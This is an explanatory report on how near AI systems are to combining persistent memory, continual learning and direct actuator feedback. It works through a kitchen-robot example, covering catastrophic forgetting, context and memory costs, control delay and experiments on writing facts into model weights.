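# How close AI is to combining persistent memory, continual learning and direct feedback from actuators

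## The three abilities and how to measure closeness

People and animals use persistent memory, continual learning and feedback from actuators together, but artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly have only one or two of these abilities. A system has persistent memory when information from earlier use survives the end of a session and can change later behaviour. It learns continually when it improves through a sequence of experiences after deployment without losing what it knew before. An actuator is a device, such as a motor, gripper or valve, that turns a signal into physical action. A system has feedback from its actuators when sensors measure what they did and the readings affect what it does next. How close current technology is to combining all three abilities in one system depends partly on definitions, because a chatbot with a notes file already meets the first definition given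 here, a spam filter meets the second and a thermostat meets the third.

A kitchen robot illustrates how the three abilities combine. On Monday its owner tells it that the cups go on the shelf beside the sink. On Thursday, after other jobs and a restart, it has to put them there without being told again. One drawer sticks, and the robot should open it better after a month than in its first week, while handling the other drawers as well as before. On each pull it also has to feel the drawer stick in time to adjust, before it pulls off the handle or spills the cutlery.

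### How a deployed model works

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and most software agents, are trained in two stages, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026). In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is a piece of text usually longer than a letter and shorter than a word. In alignment training, developers adjust the model with human feedback so that its answers are helpful and safe. Both stages change the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine what it computes, but the weights then stay fixed. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes a leading model as "trained once, frozen, and shipped", a practice that *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes to the cost and complexity of continual updates.

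In use, the model receives a context, meaning the text, images and other data for the current request, and produces its answer one token at a time. Each new token is a random draw from a probability distribution:

P(next token | last Δ tokens; θ)

Here θ is the weights and Δ is the longest context the model can take. The model adds the drawn token to the context and repeats the step. Since θ stays the same for every user and every day, anything particular to one kitchen has to enter through the tokens. The context can change behaviour a good deal. A few worked examples at the top of a request will often get the model to follow their pattern, an effect called in-context learning. The effect lasts as long as the examples stay in the context.

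Even the memory of a single conversation comes from outside the model. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the documentation for programmers who build on Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the programmer's software resends the whole conversation with each request. The programmer can even write Claude's earlier replies by hand, and the model continues from them. Message threads, a feature still in beta in December 2026, let Anthropic's servers store a conversation, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request. The software around a model that manages its context, tools and memory is called a harness, and it provides much of what users take for the model's own memory.

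Robots usually work the same way. A robot's policy is the function that maps what the robot senses to its next action. In many recent robots, the policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images, an instruction and the robot's state and outputs actions. Running the network does not change its weights, so the robot makes its hundredth pull on the sticking drawer with the same network as its first.

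### Memory and learning

A robot could save Monday's instruction to a file and still put the cups on the wrong shelf. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, proposes splitting retention into four gates: preservation, access, utilization and effect. In the kitchen, the instruction must still exist on Thursday, the harness must find it while the robot is holding a cup, the model must act on it, and the cup must end up on the right shelf as a result. A system can pass the early gates and fail a later one. Many memory tests stop at access, since they score answers to questions about an old conversation.

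Continual learning asks for improvement as well. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of 120 professional tasks that more than 50 practitioners helped to write, gives one step of learning as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

where θ is again the weights, s is whatever the system retains outside them (notes, saved procedures), e is the new experience and U is the procedure that turns experience into a change. With frozen weights θₙ₊₁ equals θₙ, and the whole change falls on s. The equation only records that something changed. To count as continual learning, the change must improve later performance and leave earlier abilities standing.

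Continual learning requires that earlier abilities survive, which separates it from transfer learning and online learning, with which people often confuse it. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* points out that transfer learning reuses knowledge from one task on another without concern for the old task, and that online learning takes in a stream of data for a single task that does not change. A robot that mastered the sticking drawer but then pulled every other drawer off its rails would have adapted, but it would have failed at continual learning. Losing earlier abilities because of training on new material is called catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen identified in 1989. Networks can also lose plasticity, which means they become less able to learn anything new after long training.

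Researchers disagree about whether better notes amount to learning. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue that they do not. They compare a person who writes a lesson in a diary, and must consult the diary to use it, with a person who has absorbed the lesson and can use it anywhere. An agent may store thousands of criticisms of its past work, but each session starts from the same weights, so without the notes it is no more competent than on its first day. *Continual Learning Exam* counts a change to the notes, the weights or both as learning, provided that later work improves. This broader definition suits a question about closeness better, because the owner of the kitchen wants the drawer open and doesn't care whether the improvement is in the notes or the weights. The objection from Xu and colleagues still has some merit here, because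 "lift slightly while pulling" fits easily into a note, but the timing and force of a good pull may not.

On the permissive definition, the quantity to measure is gain, a system's score with its accumulated experience minus its score on the same tasks without it. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) measured gain on 109 tasks set in a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. They gave the tasks one after another to Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small language model, and scored sixteen attempts at each task before the system could learn anything from it, so success could rise only through experience with earlier tasks. Averaged over the four settings, the model succeeded in 28.8% of attempts without any experience and 49.4% with the best method of replaying earlier attempts in its context, a gain of 20.6 percentage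 points.

A raw score does not measure how much a system gained from the tasks. The best system in *Continual Learning Exam* cleared 47.7% of the benchmark's 600 levels, but that figure includes what the system could already do before it saw any tasks.

### Three places to keep experience

A system can keep its experience in the context, in external memory or in the weights. The choice affects how fast it can learn, how long it retains what it learns and how many resources this takes.

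Context is the quickest to use, since new material takes effect on the next request. Anthropic compares the context window, the most text a model can take at once, to a working memory. However, the customer pays for the same material again on every request. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Opus 5.5 in late 2026 took up to a million tokens at $4 per million, or $0.20 per million for material still held in a short-lived cache on the company's servers. A robot that sent a million tokens of kitchen history with each request would therefore cost $4 per request, or 20 cents with the cache, before any charge for output. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that performance can also fall sharply depending on the length of the context and the position of the relevant passage, even within the official limit.

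External memory consists of notes, logs or databases that sit outside the model and that the harness reads back into the context. Adding entries is easy, people can inspect and correct them, and they remain usable after the model is replaced. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that feedback stored by one model was also useful to others. Retrieving the right entry is harder. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses the term functional forgetting for a record that still exists but ranks too low for a search to return it. Old and contradictory entries also pile up. If the owner moves the cups again on Wednesday, the store holds two instructions about cups, and the robot needs a way to tell which one is current.

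A lesson stored in the weights takes up no context, needs no search, and may carry over to situations unlike the one it came from. But every update requires a round of training, which can damage other abilities, and there is no easy way to find and delete a single lesson afterwards. Developers often limit the damage by keeping the main network fixed and training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Mirtaheri and colleagues trained such adapters during use, and the best combination of adapter and replayed context reached 51.6%, only 2.2 points above the best result with context alone. Most of the gain in that test came from the context. The tasks were all on a computer, so the results are weak evidence about physical skills such as pulling a drawer by hand.

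Some systems also save a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, so it doesn't have to process the same text again. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* treats these saved activations as a separate place to store experience. They work only with the model that produced them, and for the kitchen robot they are in effect context the model has already processed.

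Several researchers propose splitting learning between an external store and the model itself. In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) propose that a system save new experience to the store at once and occasionally train the useful part into the model. They argue that a store that only grows becomes unwieldy, that compressing it risks losing something important, and that a frozen model cannot adapt to a deep change in its surroundings. Theirs is a position paper that offers a design but no experiments. The split fits the kitchen example fairly well, because the place for the cups may change next week and so suits a note, while handling the drawer is a skill the robot will need for years and so suits training.

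### Two senses of feedback, and what makes it direct

The word feedback covers two signals that work on very different timescales. A corrective signal changes the next movement. Control in which sensor readings of the result alter the next command is a closed loop, and its simplest form is a rule such as

command = K × (target − measurement)

where K sets how strongly the machine reacts to an error. If the drawer should slide at ten centimetres a second and slows to two, the rule increases the pull. This particular rule would serve the kitchen badly. Once the drawer stops altogether, the error stays at ten centimetres a second and the pull settles at 10 × K, which may be too weak to free the drawer if K is small and strong enough to jerk it open if K is large. A good policy would recognise the sticking and change the manner of the pull, perhaps by easing off and lifting.

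Timing matters as much as the rule. Many learned policies produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, in one step. If a chunk covers one second and the drawer sticks after a tenth of a second, the robot spends the remaining nine tenths following a plan made before the drawer stuck, unless a faster, lower-level controller intervenes.

A learning signal changes later attempts. The outcome of the pull (open, stuck, handle loose) becomes a score, which the system uses to pull differently tomorrow. The usual method is reinforcement learning, training that makes actions followed by high reward more likely. A learning signal can be useful after the movement is over, but a corrective signal is useless if it arrives late. A thermostat corrects the temperature all day without learning to do it better. A metal press might stamp each part with a preset stroke, measure the finished part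 and adjust the stroke for the next one. It would then learn from every result without correcting any movement under way. A claim that a robot "uses feedback" could refer to either signal, and the kitchen robot needs both.

Feedback is direct when the readings reach the model that decides on the movement. Some models output motor commands themselves, such as joint positions or gripper forces, many times a second, and receive the results as they go. Others choose from a set of skills that engineers built beforehand. A language model might issue the call "open drawer 3". A separate controller then pulls the drawer, using its own feedback to adjust the movement, and reports "done" or "failed". The kitchen robot could note that drawer 3 fails often, try again, or ask its owner for help, but the model could not change the pull itself, because it never receives the forces. Calling skills can therefore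 give the model a coarse signal to learn from, but only the controller gets the feedback needed to correct the movement.

None of the three abilities needs the others. A chatbot with saved notes can remember its user's name for years without getting better at anything or moving anything. A spam filter that updates its weights whenever a user marks a message improves steadily but keeps no record of individual messages and has no actuator. Memory and learning are not fully separate, because an improvement that disappeared at the end of each session would not be continual learning. Every continual learner therefore retains something, but not necessarily a record of any single event. A robot could become excellent at handling the drawer through weight updates and still have no record of what its owner said about the cups.

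### Four stages of closeness

"Close" can mean that a method works in a simulator or that a customer relies on it, and those may be years apart. A four-stage scale distinguishes these meanings. It relies on interventions, which are moments when a person takes over from, corrects or resets a robot, or steps in to repair a software system's work.

| Stage | What someone has shown | The kitchen robot at this stage |
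|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ability works in simulation or on test tasks | It opens a simulated sticking drawer, or recalls the place for the cups in a test |
| 2 | The ability works on real hardware or with real users, under researchers' supervision | It works in a laboratory kitchen with an engineer beside it |
| 3 | Customers pay for it, and people intervene regularly | It works in homes, and a remote operator takes over several times a week |
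| 4 | Customers pay for it, and people do not intervene regularly | It works in homes for months, and a person steps in only for a rare fault |

Each ability gets its own stage, and so does the combination. On any given job, the combination can't be at a higher stage than the weakest ability, and it may be at a lower one, because abilities shown in three separate machines may not all work in one. The stages cover only learned models on varied tasks. Thermostats have used feedback without supervision in paid service for generations, so counting them would put actuator feedback at stage 4, but we would learn nothing from that about how a robot would handle an unfamiliar drawer. *Continual Learning Exam* uses a different scale, with five tiers that run from systems that learn by fixed rules to systems that set their own research goals. Those tiers grade how independently a system learns, but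 not whether it works on real hardware or whether anyone pays for it, so a system could move up several tiers and still be at stage 1.

Different kinds of evidence can support different stages on the scale. A mathematical result can show that something is impossible or resource-intensive under stated assumptions, but not whether a given machine meets those assumptions. Controlled experiments on software can show what caused a gain, because researchers can run the same tasks with and without the accumulated experience. However, the researchers choose the tasks, and success on them counts as stage 1. Trials on real robots add friction, delay and worn parts, but they are usually few and take place in the laboratory that built the system. A prototype that joins several abilities proves that they can share one machine, though a handful of successful runs cannot establish how often they will work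 together. Only products in daily use provide evidence for stages 3 and 4, but companies choose what to publish and have reason to leave out how often humans intervene. Forecasts record what informed people expect and can combine evidence that no single experiment covers, but they cannot justify moving any ability up a stage.

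## What theory says about the limits

Four constraints from theory apply to a robot that has to remember, learn and act. Training on new material can damage old skills. Experience kept in the context takes up memory for as long as the model uses it. Delayed sensor readings limit how strongly a controller can react. The world may also contain more than any fixed model can represent, in which case a robot would have to keep adapting for as long as it operates.

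### Interference between old and new learning

A network learns by gradient descent. For each task, a loss function L measures how far the network's output is from the right one, and the gradient g lists how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. A training step on new data moves the weights against the new task's gradient:

θ′ = θ − η g_new

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The step also changes the loss on any old task. If the step is small, calculus gives the change to first order:

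L_old(θ′) − L_old(θ) ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. When it is positive, the step also lowers the old loss, and when it is negative, the step raises it. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) call these cases transfer and interference, respectively, in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*.

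Both cases can occur in a controller with only two weights. Suppose it sets the force of a pull to w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ describe the drawer, and its loss is half the squared error. The weights start at (1, 0.5) and the learning rate is 0.1. The old drawer has x = (1, 1) and needs a force of 2 units. The controller gives 1.5, so the old loss is 0.125 and its gradient is (−0.5, −0.5). The new drawer has x = (1, 0), and the controller gives it a force of 1.

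| | New drawer needs a force of 2 | New drawer needs a force of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the new drawer | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dot product with the old gradient | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Predicted change in the old loss | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Weights after the step | (1.1, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.5) |
| Actual change in the old loss | −0.045 | +0.055 |

If the new drawer is heavy, raising w₁ corrects the errors on both drawers. If the new drawer has a spring and opens by itself, learning it lowers w₁, and the already too weak pull on the old drawer gets weaker.

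The predictions are off by 0.005 because the formula leaves out curvature, which is how the gradient changes as the weights move. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) uses a standard inequality that caps this error at (βη²/2)‖g‖², where β is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change and g is the gradient that drives the step. The paper applies the inequality to a single task, but it holds for any small movement of the weights. Curvature matters most for skills the network has already mastered. Their gradient is zero, so to first order the first step of new training does them no harm. Once the weights move, the old skill's gradient is no longer zero and opposes the new one, and the interference formula applies from then on.

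Stability is the ability to keep old skills, and plasticity is the ability to learn new ones quickly. Carpenter and Grossberg described the conflict between them in 1987, and it follows from the formula. To leave the old loss unchanged, a step has to be at right angles to the old gradient. For the spring-loaded drawer, the part of the new gradient that meets this condition is (0.5, −0.5). A step along it takes the weights to (0.95, 0.55), so the old drawer still gets exactly 1.5. But the loss on the new drawer falls by only 0.049, compared with 0.095 for an unrestricted step, so fully protecting the old skill makes learning about half as fast here.

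In this example the only loss is time, since the weights (0, 2) give the right force for both drawers. A third drawer with x = (0, 1) that needs a force of 1 would require w₂ = 1, and no pair of weights would work for all three. Each task uses up some of the directions in which the weights can move freely, and a network has only as many directions as it has weights. However, *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) found that widening a network, which adds weights, reduces forgetting only when it also reduces feature learning, meaning how much the network's internal representations change during training.

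Engineers can change the sign of the dot product. The most common method is replay, which mixes stored old examples into each batch of new ones. If old examples make up a share α of the batch, the old loss changes by about

−η [α‖g_old‖² + (1 − α)(g_old · g_new)]

With the spring-loaded drawer, a replay share of 25% halves the damage, from 0.05 to 0.025, and a share of 50% cancels it. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) tried the same shares on models of up to 6 billion weights that learned one human language after another. Replay made learning more stable, and so did a training method that rewards gradients for pointing the same way. A share of 50% doubles the computation for each step. The researchers found that a 25% share was a better use of computing power than a larger model, but that raising the share to 50% was not.

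The first-order formula holds for any network with a smooth loss and small steps, but it does not predict how much a given network will forget. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2025) proves explicit bounds on forgetting in terms of the number of tasks, the number of examples and the width of the network. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and tasks whose data clusters lie at right angles to each other, conditions very different from a robot's drawer tasks. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), further training can reverse some of the forgetting that is measured.

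### What a guarantee against forgetting costs

The two drawers also illustrate what it takes never to forget. The weights work for the old drawer if w₁ + w₂ = 2 and for the spring-loaded one if w₁ = 0. Each condition is a line on a plane, and only the point where the lines cross works for both drawers. *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) generalizes this picture. Each task has a set of weight settings that work for it, and a learner that never forgets must always choose weights that lie in every set so far. Finding where lines cross is easy, but for sets of arbitrary shape the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Under mild conditions, the learner also needs a perfect memory of its past tasks. Knoblauch and colleagues think this explains why replay tends to beat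 methods that keep no examples and only discourage changes to important weights.

How much memory a learner needs is the subject of *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, in which Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) proved that a learner that sees each of k tasks once can need at least

constant × k d b / ε bits

Here d measures how rich the set of possible rules is, b is the number of bits that describe one example, and ε is the error the learner may make on each task. Going from 10 tasks to 100 takes ten times the memory, so learning the tasks in one model saves no memory over keeping a separate model for each. The proof treats the learner's memory as messages passed between three people. Alice sees the early tasks and writes to Bob, who sees the last task and writes to Charlie, who has to label a single example. Because Alice does not know which task the example will come from, a short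 message from her will almost certainly leave out what Charlie needs.

If the learner can go through the tasks c times, the memory needed falls to about (k/ε)^(2/c) × d b, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 100 tasks and an error of 1%, the factor in front of d b is 10,000 with one pass and 10 with eight. Chen and colleagues point out that robots often return to similar surroundings. A kitchen robot, for example, opens the same drawers every day.

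Neither theorem rules out a useful robot. Knoblauch and colleagues require a guarantee for any sequence of tasks, however unrelated, and Chen and colleagues prove their lower bound with a family of tasks designed to be hard. A robot has an easier problem if its drawers resemble each other and it is allowed to forget one occasionally. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026), a preprint, claims more broadly that no learner can combine zero forgetting, learning one task at a time and a fixed number of weights. That can be true only when tasks conflict or need more capacity than the weights provide, because tasks that use separate weights do not interfere.

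### Keeping everything in the context

A robot could avoid interference by leaving its weights alone and keeping all its experience in the context. One camera frame a second, at 256 tokens a frame, gives

256 × 86,400 = 22,118,400 tokens a day

A context of a million tokens would be full after 65 minutes. Running one day's frames through Claude Opus 5.5 once would cost about $88 at Anthropic's price of $4 per million tokens. It would take 23 requests, none of which would have access to the frames in the others.

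Storing the pictures is not the problem. At 100 kilobytes each, a day's frames take up 8.6 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap drive. The difficulty is the fast memory that the model needs while it runs. Most large language models are transformers, whose saved activations are two lists of numbers for each token in every layer: a key, which the model uses to judge whether the token is relevant, and a value, which holds its content. The memory they take up is

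2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

where heads are the parallel units in each layer that store their own keys and values. A fairly small model might have 32 layers, 8 such heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. That comes to 131,072 bytes for each token and 2.9 terabytes for a day of video. A processor with 200 gigabytes to spare would be full in about 100 minutes. The computation grows as well, because in the standard design the model compares each new token with all the stored ones.

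Engineers can reduce every factor in the formula except time. Storing each number in half a byte and keeping one frame in ten would cut the total fortyfold, to about 72 gigabytes a day, and the same processor's memory would then hold almost three days of data. To run for years, the robot has to search an external store for a few relevant frames or compress what it keeps.

However well a robot compresses its history, a memory of B bits can be in at most 2^B states. If more histories than that are possible, at least two of them produce the same memory, and the robot cannot tell them apart from memory alone. For example, two drawers that may each be stuck or free have four possible histories, but a one-bit memory can distinguish only two.

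Much of what a camera records is repetition, and a robot loses nothing by storing an empty kitchen once. But fitting a year of frames into a million tokens leaves one token for every 31.5 seconds. Like Alice, the robot must choose what else to keep before it knows what it will need. The owner's instruction about the cups takes perhaps twenty tokens and is clearly worth keeping. The small lift that freed the sticking drawer may appear in only two of the day's 86,400 frames, and the robot has no way to tell they matter until the drawer sticks again.

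A trained neural network can also serve as the memory, with a fixed size and no list of entries. Dorovatas and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem, because the memory network must then learn continually and can itself suffer catastrophic forgetting.

### Delay between sensing and acting

A robot with a perfect memory would still fumble if its sensor readings arrived too late, because an object moves a distance equal to its speed times the delay before the robot responds. A cup sliding along a tray at 0.5 m/s travels 10 cm in 200 ms, more than the width of most cups.

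For a movement that goes back and forth, the useful measure is the phase lag, the fraction of a cycle by which the response trails the movement, in degrees:

phase lag = 360 × f × delay

where f is the number of cycles a second. With a delay of 200 ms, the lag is 72 degrees at 1 Hz, or a fifth of a cycle. At 2.5 Hz it reaches 180 degrees, so the correction for an upward swing arrives during the downward swing and adds to the movement it should cancel.

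Delay therefore limits how strongly a controller can react. Consider a controller that sets the speed of a hand to K × (target − measurement), and a hand that follows this command exactly. Without delay, any positive K brings the hand to its target. With a delay τ, the hand settles only if K × τ is below π/2, or about 1.57. K must therefore stay below about 7.9 per second when the delay is 200 ms, and below about 785 per second when it is 2 ms. This limit is exact for the idealised hand. Real arms have mass and flexible joints, so they usually need a lower K.

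Delay is more serious when the robot is in contact with an object. Suppose the hand is pulling a drawer at 10 cm/s when the drawer jams. If the robot takes 200 ms to react, the hand's target position moves another 2 cm in that time. If the arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the pull grows by 40 newtons, roughly the weight of a 4 kg load. With a delay of 2 ms, the increase is 0.4 newtons.

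Robots whose models are too slow to control the motors directly use layered controllers. The large model processes the scene and sets targets a few times a second, while a small controller near the motors reads the joint positions and forces hundreds of times a second and corrects the movement. The small controller can limit the force on a jammed drawer, but it is too simple to work out that lifting the drawer would free it. A large model that ran fast enough would not need the small controller.

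Action chunks solve a related problem. Suppose an arm needs 50 commands a second and the model takes 200 ms to produce an output. If each output were one command, the arm would have no new command for nine steps in every ten. Ten commands at a time are just enough to fill the gap, and in general

commands per chunk × time per command ≥ delay

Longer chunks can make the movement smoother, but a robot that runs every chunk to its end can take as long as the chunk plus the delay to react. That is 0.4 seconds for ten commands and 1.2 seconds for fifty, and in 1.2 seconds the sliding cup moves 60 cm.

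The formulas stay the same as technology improves, but smaller models, faster chips and computers on board the robot all reduce the delay. A robot that relies on a data centre 1,000 km away has to wait at least 10 ms for a signal to travel there and back through optical fibre, however fast the computers are. A robot can also make up for delay by predicting regular motion, for example by aiming 10 cm ahead of a cup that slides steadily, but it cannot predict when a drawer will jam for the first time.

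### Whether the world is too large for a fixed model

Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, published in 2024, holds that the world is so much larger than any agent that no fixed model can represent it well. They argue that an agent should therefore keep updating an approximate model for as long as it runs. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they say that simulators are too small as well, and Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

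A small example shows how continued updating can help even when nothing in the world changes. One drawer always needs a pull of 10 newtons and another always needs 20, but the controller has room for only one number, w. After each pull, it moves w halfway towards the force y that the drawer needed:

w ← w + 0.5 (y − w)

The table compares this rule with three others. The robot either opens one drawer ten times in a row before switching, or switches after every pull.

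| Rule | Mean squared error, ten pulls in a row | Mean squared error, switching every pull |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull with 15 newtons, the best fixed value | 25 | 25 |
| Keep updating w | 13.3 | 44.4 |
| Repeat the force that the previous pull needed | 10 | 100 |
| Store one number for each drawer | 0 | 0 |

Updating w beats the best fixed value when the robot stays with one drawer for a while, because w then only has to suit that drawer. Updating does worse than the fixed value when the robot switches drawers constantly. A controller that can store separate values for both drawers never needs to update, so the argument depends on the world being too large for the model to represent fully and on the agent staying with one part of it for a while at a time.

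The first of these conditions holds for any physical machine that tries to represent everything. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) gives one reason, which is that a complete model of the world would have to include the agent itself, and the self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, treat the agent as a finite program that runs inside its environment. Such an agent is always too small to produce some behaviours, however much capacity it has. They define a quantity called interactivity:

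interactivity = K(future) − K(future given past)

An agent's interactivity is high when its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. Because this length can't be computed in general, researchers used prediction errors instead and proved that an agent that maximises this version of interactivity does worse if it stops learning.

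That theorem is weaker than it sounds because an agent has to keep learning to score well on its measure, interactivity. Lewandowski and colleagues note that interactivity is "trivially zero" once the part of the agent that makes predictions stops changing. A robot that only has to open drawers has a different goal, and nobody has proved that it would do worse with fixed weights. In the researchers' simulations, standard deep networks failed to sustain interactivity, which may be related to loss of plasticity, while simpler linear networks succeeded.

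The main reply to the big world hypothesis is that a large enough pretrained model can adapt from context alone. The essay *scaling hypothesis* made an early version of this argument using GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 could translate, do arithmetic and unscramble words after being given a few examples, without further training. The rule that repeats the previous force works in the same way. Its instruction never changes, but when the pulls come in stretches, it has the lowest error of the three rules that can store only one number, because it uses the recent past. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with another idea that favours large fixed models, the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that deep networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

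Evidence about scale does not settle the disagreement. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), inspired by the steady improvement of language models as they grow, proposes that a good test world for continual learning should keep rewarding agents for extra capacity. Supporters of large fixed models can cite the same improvement as a reason to build bigger ones, while supporters of continual learning can reply that a model that still gains from more capacity has not yet fully modeled its world.

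The reply also depends on two conditions. The relevant experience has to be in the context when the robot needs it, so the limits on storage and compression still apply. The pretrained weights must also already contain a way to use that experience. A frozen model that has learned to adjust its force from recent pulls could handle a drawer stiffer than any it has met. But if a drawer needs a movement the model cannot produce, notes about past failures will not be enough, and the weights or the robot's set of skills would have to change.

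## Experiments that write new knowledge into the weights

A robot can learn a new fact or movement through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small amount of new material. One round often works well enough. It is much less clear whether a model can go through hundreds of rounds, each starting from the previous round's weights, and still use what it learned early on. Researchers mostly study this with written facts, because it is easy to invent facts and check whether a model knows them.

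### How training can protect old knowledge

Replay needs examples of old tasks, but a model can generate imitations if nobody kept any. In work described in *Continual Learning in Transition*, Ibrahim and colleagues trained models of up to 10 billion weights on new text along with a small amount of old text, raising the learning rate again at the start of each round. The models lost almost no performance on the old text. But *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model needs more and more replay as it gains experience. Storing raw examples also raises privacy concerns, according to *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), and a kitchen robot's examples would be recordings of its owner's home.

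The best-known method that protects important weights instead of keeping examples is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017. It trains the network to minimise

L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θ* is the weights after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old answers depend on weight i, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Because the penalty treats each weight separately, it can keep the controller from reaching weights that suit both tasks. Suppose the two-weight controller has learned the old drawer with weights (1, 1), which give the right force of 2, and must now learn the spring-loaded drawer, which uses only w₁ and needs a force of 0. Both weights matter equally to the old drawer, so F is 1 for each. With λ = 1, training settles at (0.5, 1). The controller then pulls the old drawer with 1.5 units and the new one with 0.5, so it gets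 both wrong. The weights (0, 2) would suit both drawers, but the penalty holds w₂ at 1. Replay with equal shares of old and new examples reaches (0, 2), because the old drawer is still in the training data.

A LoRA adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, and developers train only those two. For a weight matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) has 65,536 numbers, 1.6% of the 4.2 million in the full matrix. If every task keeps its own adapter, the tasks cannot overwrite each other, but the system must store all the adapters and pick the right one for each request. Merging the adapters into the main weights avoids this, but the tasks then interfere with each other again.

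Distillation trains one model, the student, to give the same probabilities as another, the teacher. The teacher can be a copy of the model from before the update, which helps the student keep its old behaviour. Distillation can also write a new fact into the weights. The teacher has the fact in its context, the student gets the same question without the fact, and training brings the student's answers closer to the teacher's by reducing

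KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens and is zero when the two models assign them the same probabilities. This version, called forward KL, gives most weight to tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability. Reverse KL swaps the two models, so it gives most weight to tokens to which the student assigns high probability. In off-policy distillation, the student trains on text the teacher wrote beforehand. In on-policy distillation, it trains on text it writes itself, so the teacher's probabilities correct the student's own mistakes.

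### Twenty invented facts in a row

The most direct test of these methods on facts is *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026), from the company Base Labs. The researchers wrote twenty invented facts, such as that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C, into Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before starting the next.

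The researchers compared two kinds of training material. In repeated-statement training, the model repeatedly saw the same sentence in two fixed formats. In varied-example training, it saw 24 examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in some scenario and contrasts with common knowledge. The researchers then asked new questions, such as whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that only stated the fact. Under lenient grading, the original model got 4% of the questions right without the facts and 91% with the relevant fact in its context.

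After learning a single fact from repeated statements, the model could recite it better than it could reason with it. Its lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points above its strict score, compared with 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples. Training on the repeated sentence for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve its reasoning.

After the twentieth fact, the researchers went back and tested the first nineteen, using strict grading:

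| How the model learned every fact | Correct answers about the first nineteen facts |
|---|---|
| Direct training on repeated statements | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 27% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 31% |
| Direct training on varied examples | 46% |

The three distillation runs used the same varied questions as the best method, so the questions alone do not explain its lead. On a second set of invented facts, repeated statements scored 2.9% and varied examples scored 36.8%.

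In another experiment, researchers trained a model on one fact and then on ten others, choosing repeated statements or varied examples independently for each step. When the later facts came as repeated statements, the model correctly answered 9.0% of questions about the first fact if it had learned that fact from repeated statements, and 7.8% if it had learned it from varied examples. When the later facts came as varied examples, the scores were 47.8% and 44.2%. Retention therefore depended mainly on how the model learned the later facts, and teaching the first fact well did little to protect it.

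Since successive updates seemed to damage each other, O'Neill and colleagues also tried to keep them apart with O-LoRA, which penalises a new adapter for responding to the same input directions as earlier adapters. The penalty cut the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. On questions that required applying or combining facts, accuracy was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to count as an improvement. The overlap was already close to zero before the penalty, so there was little to remove. Overlap of this kind doesn't seem to be the main cause of the forgetting in this experiment.

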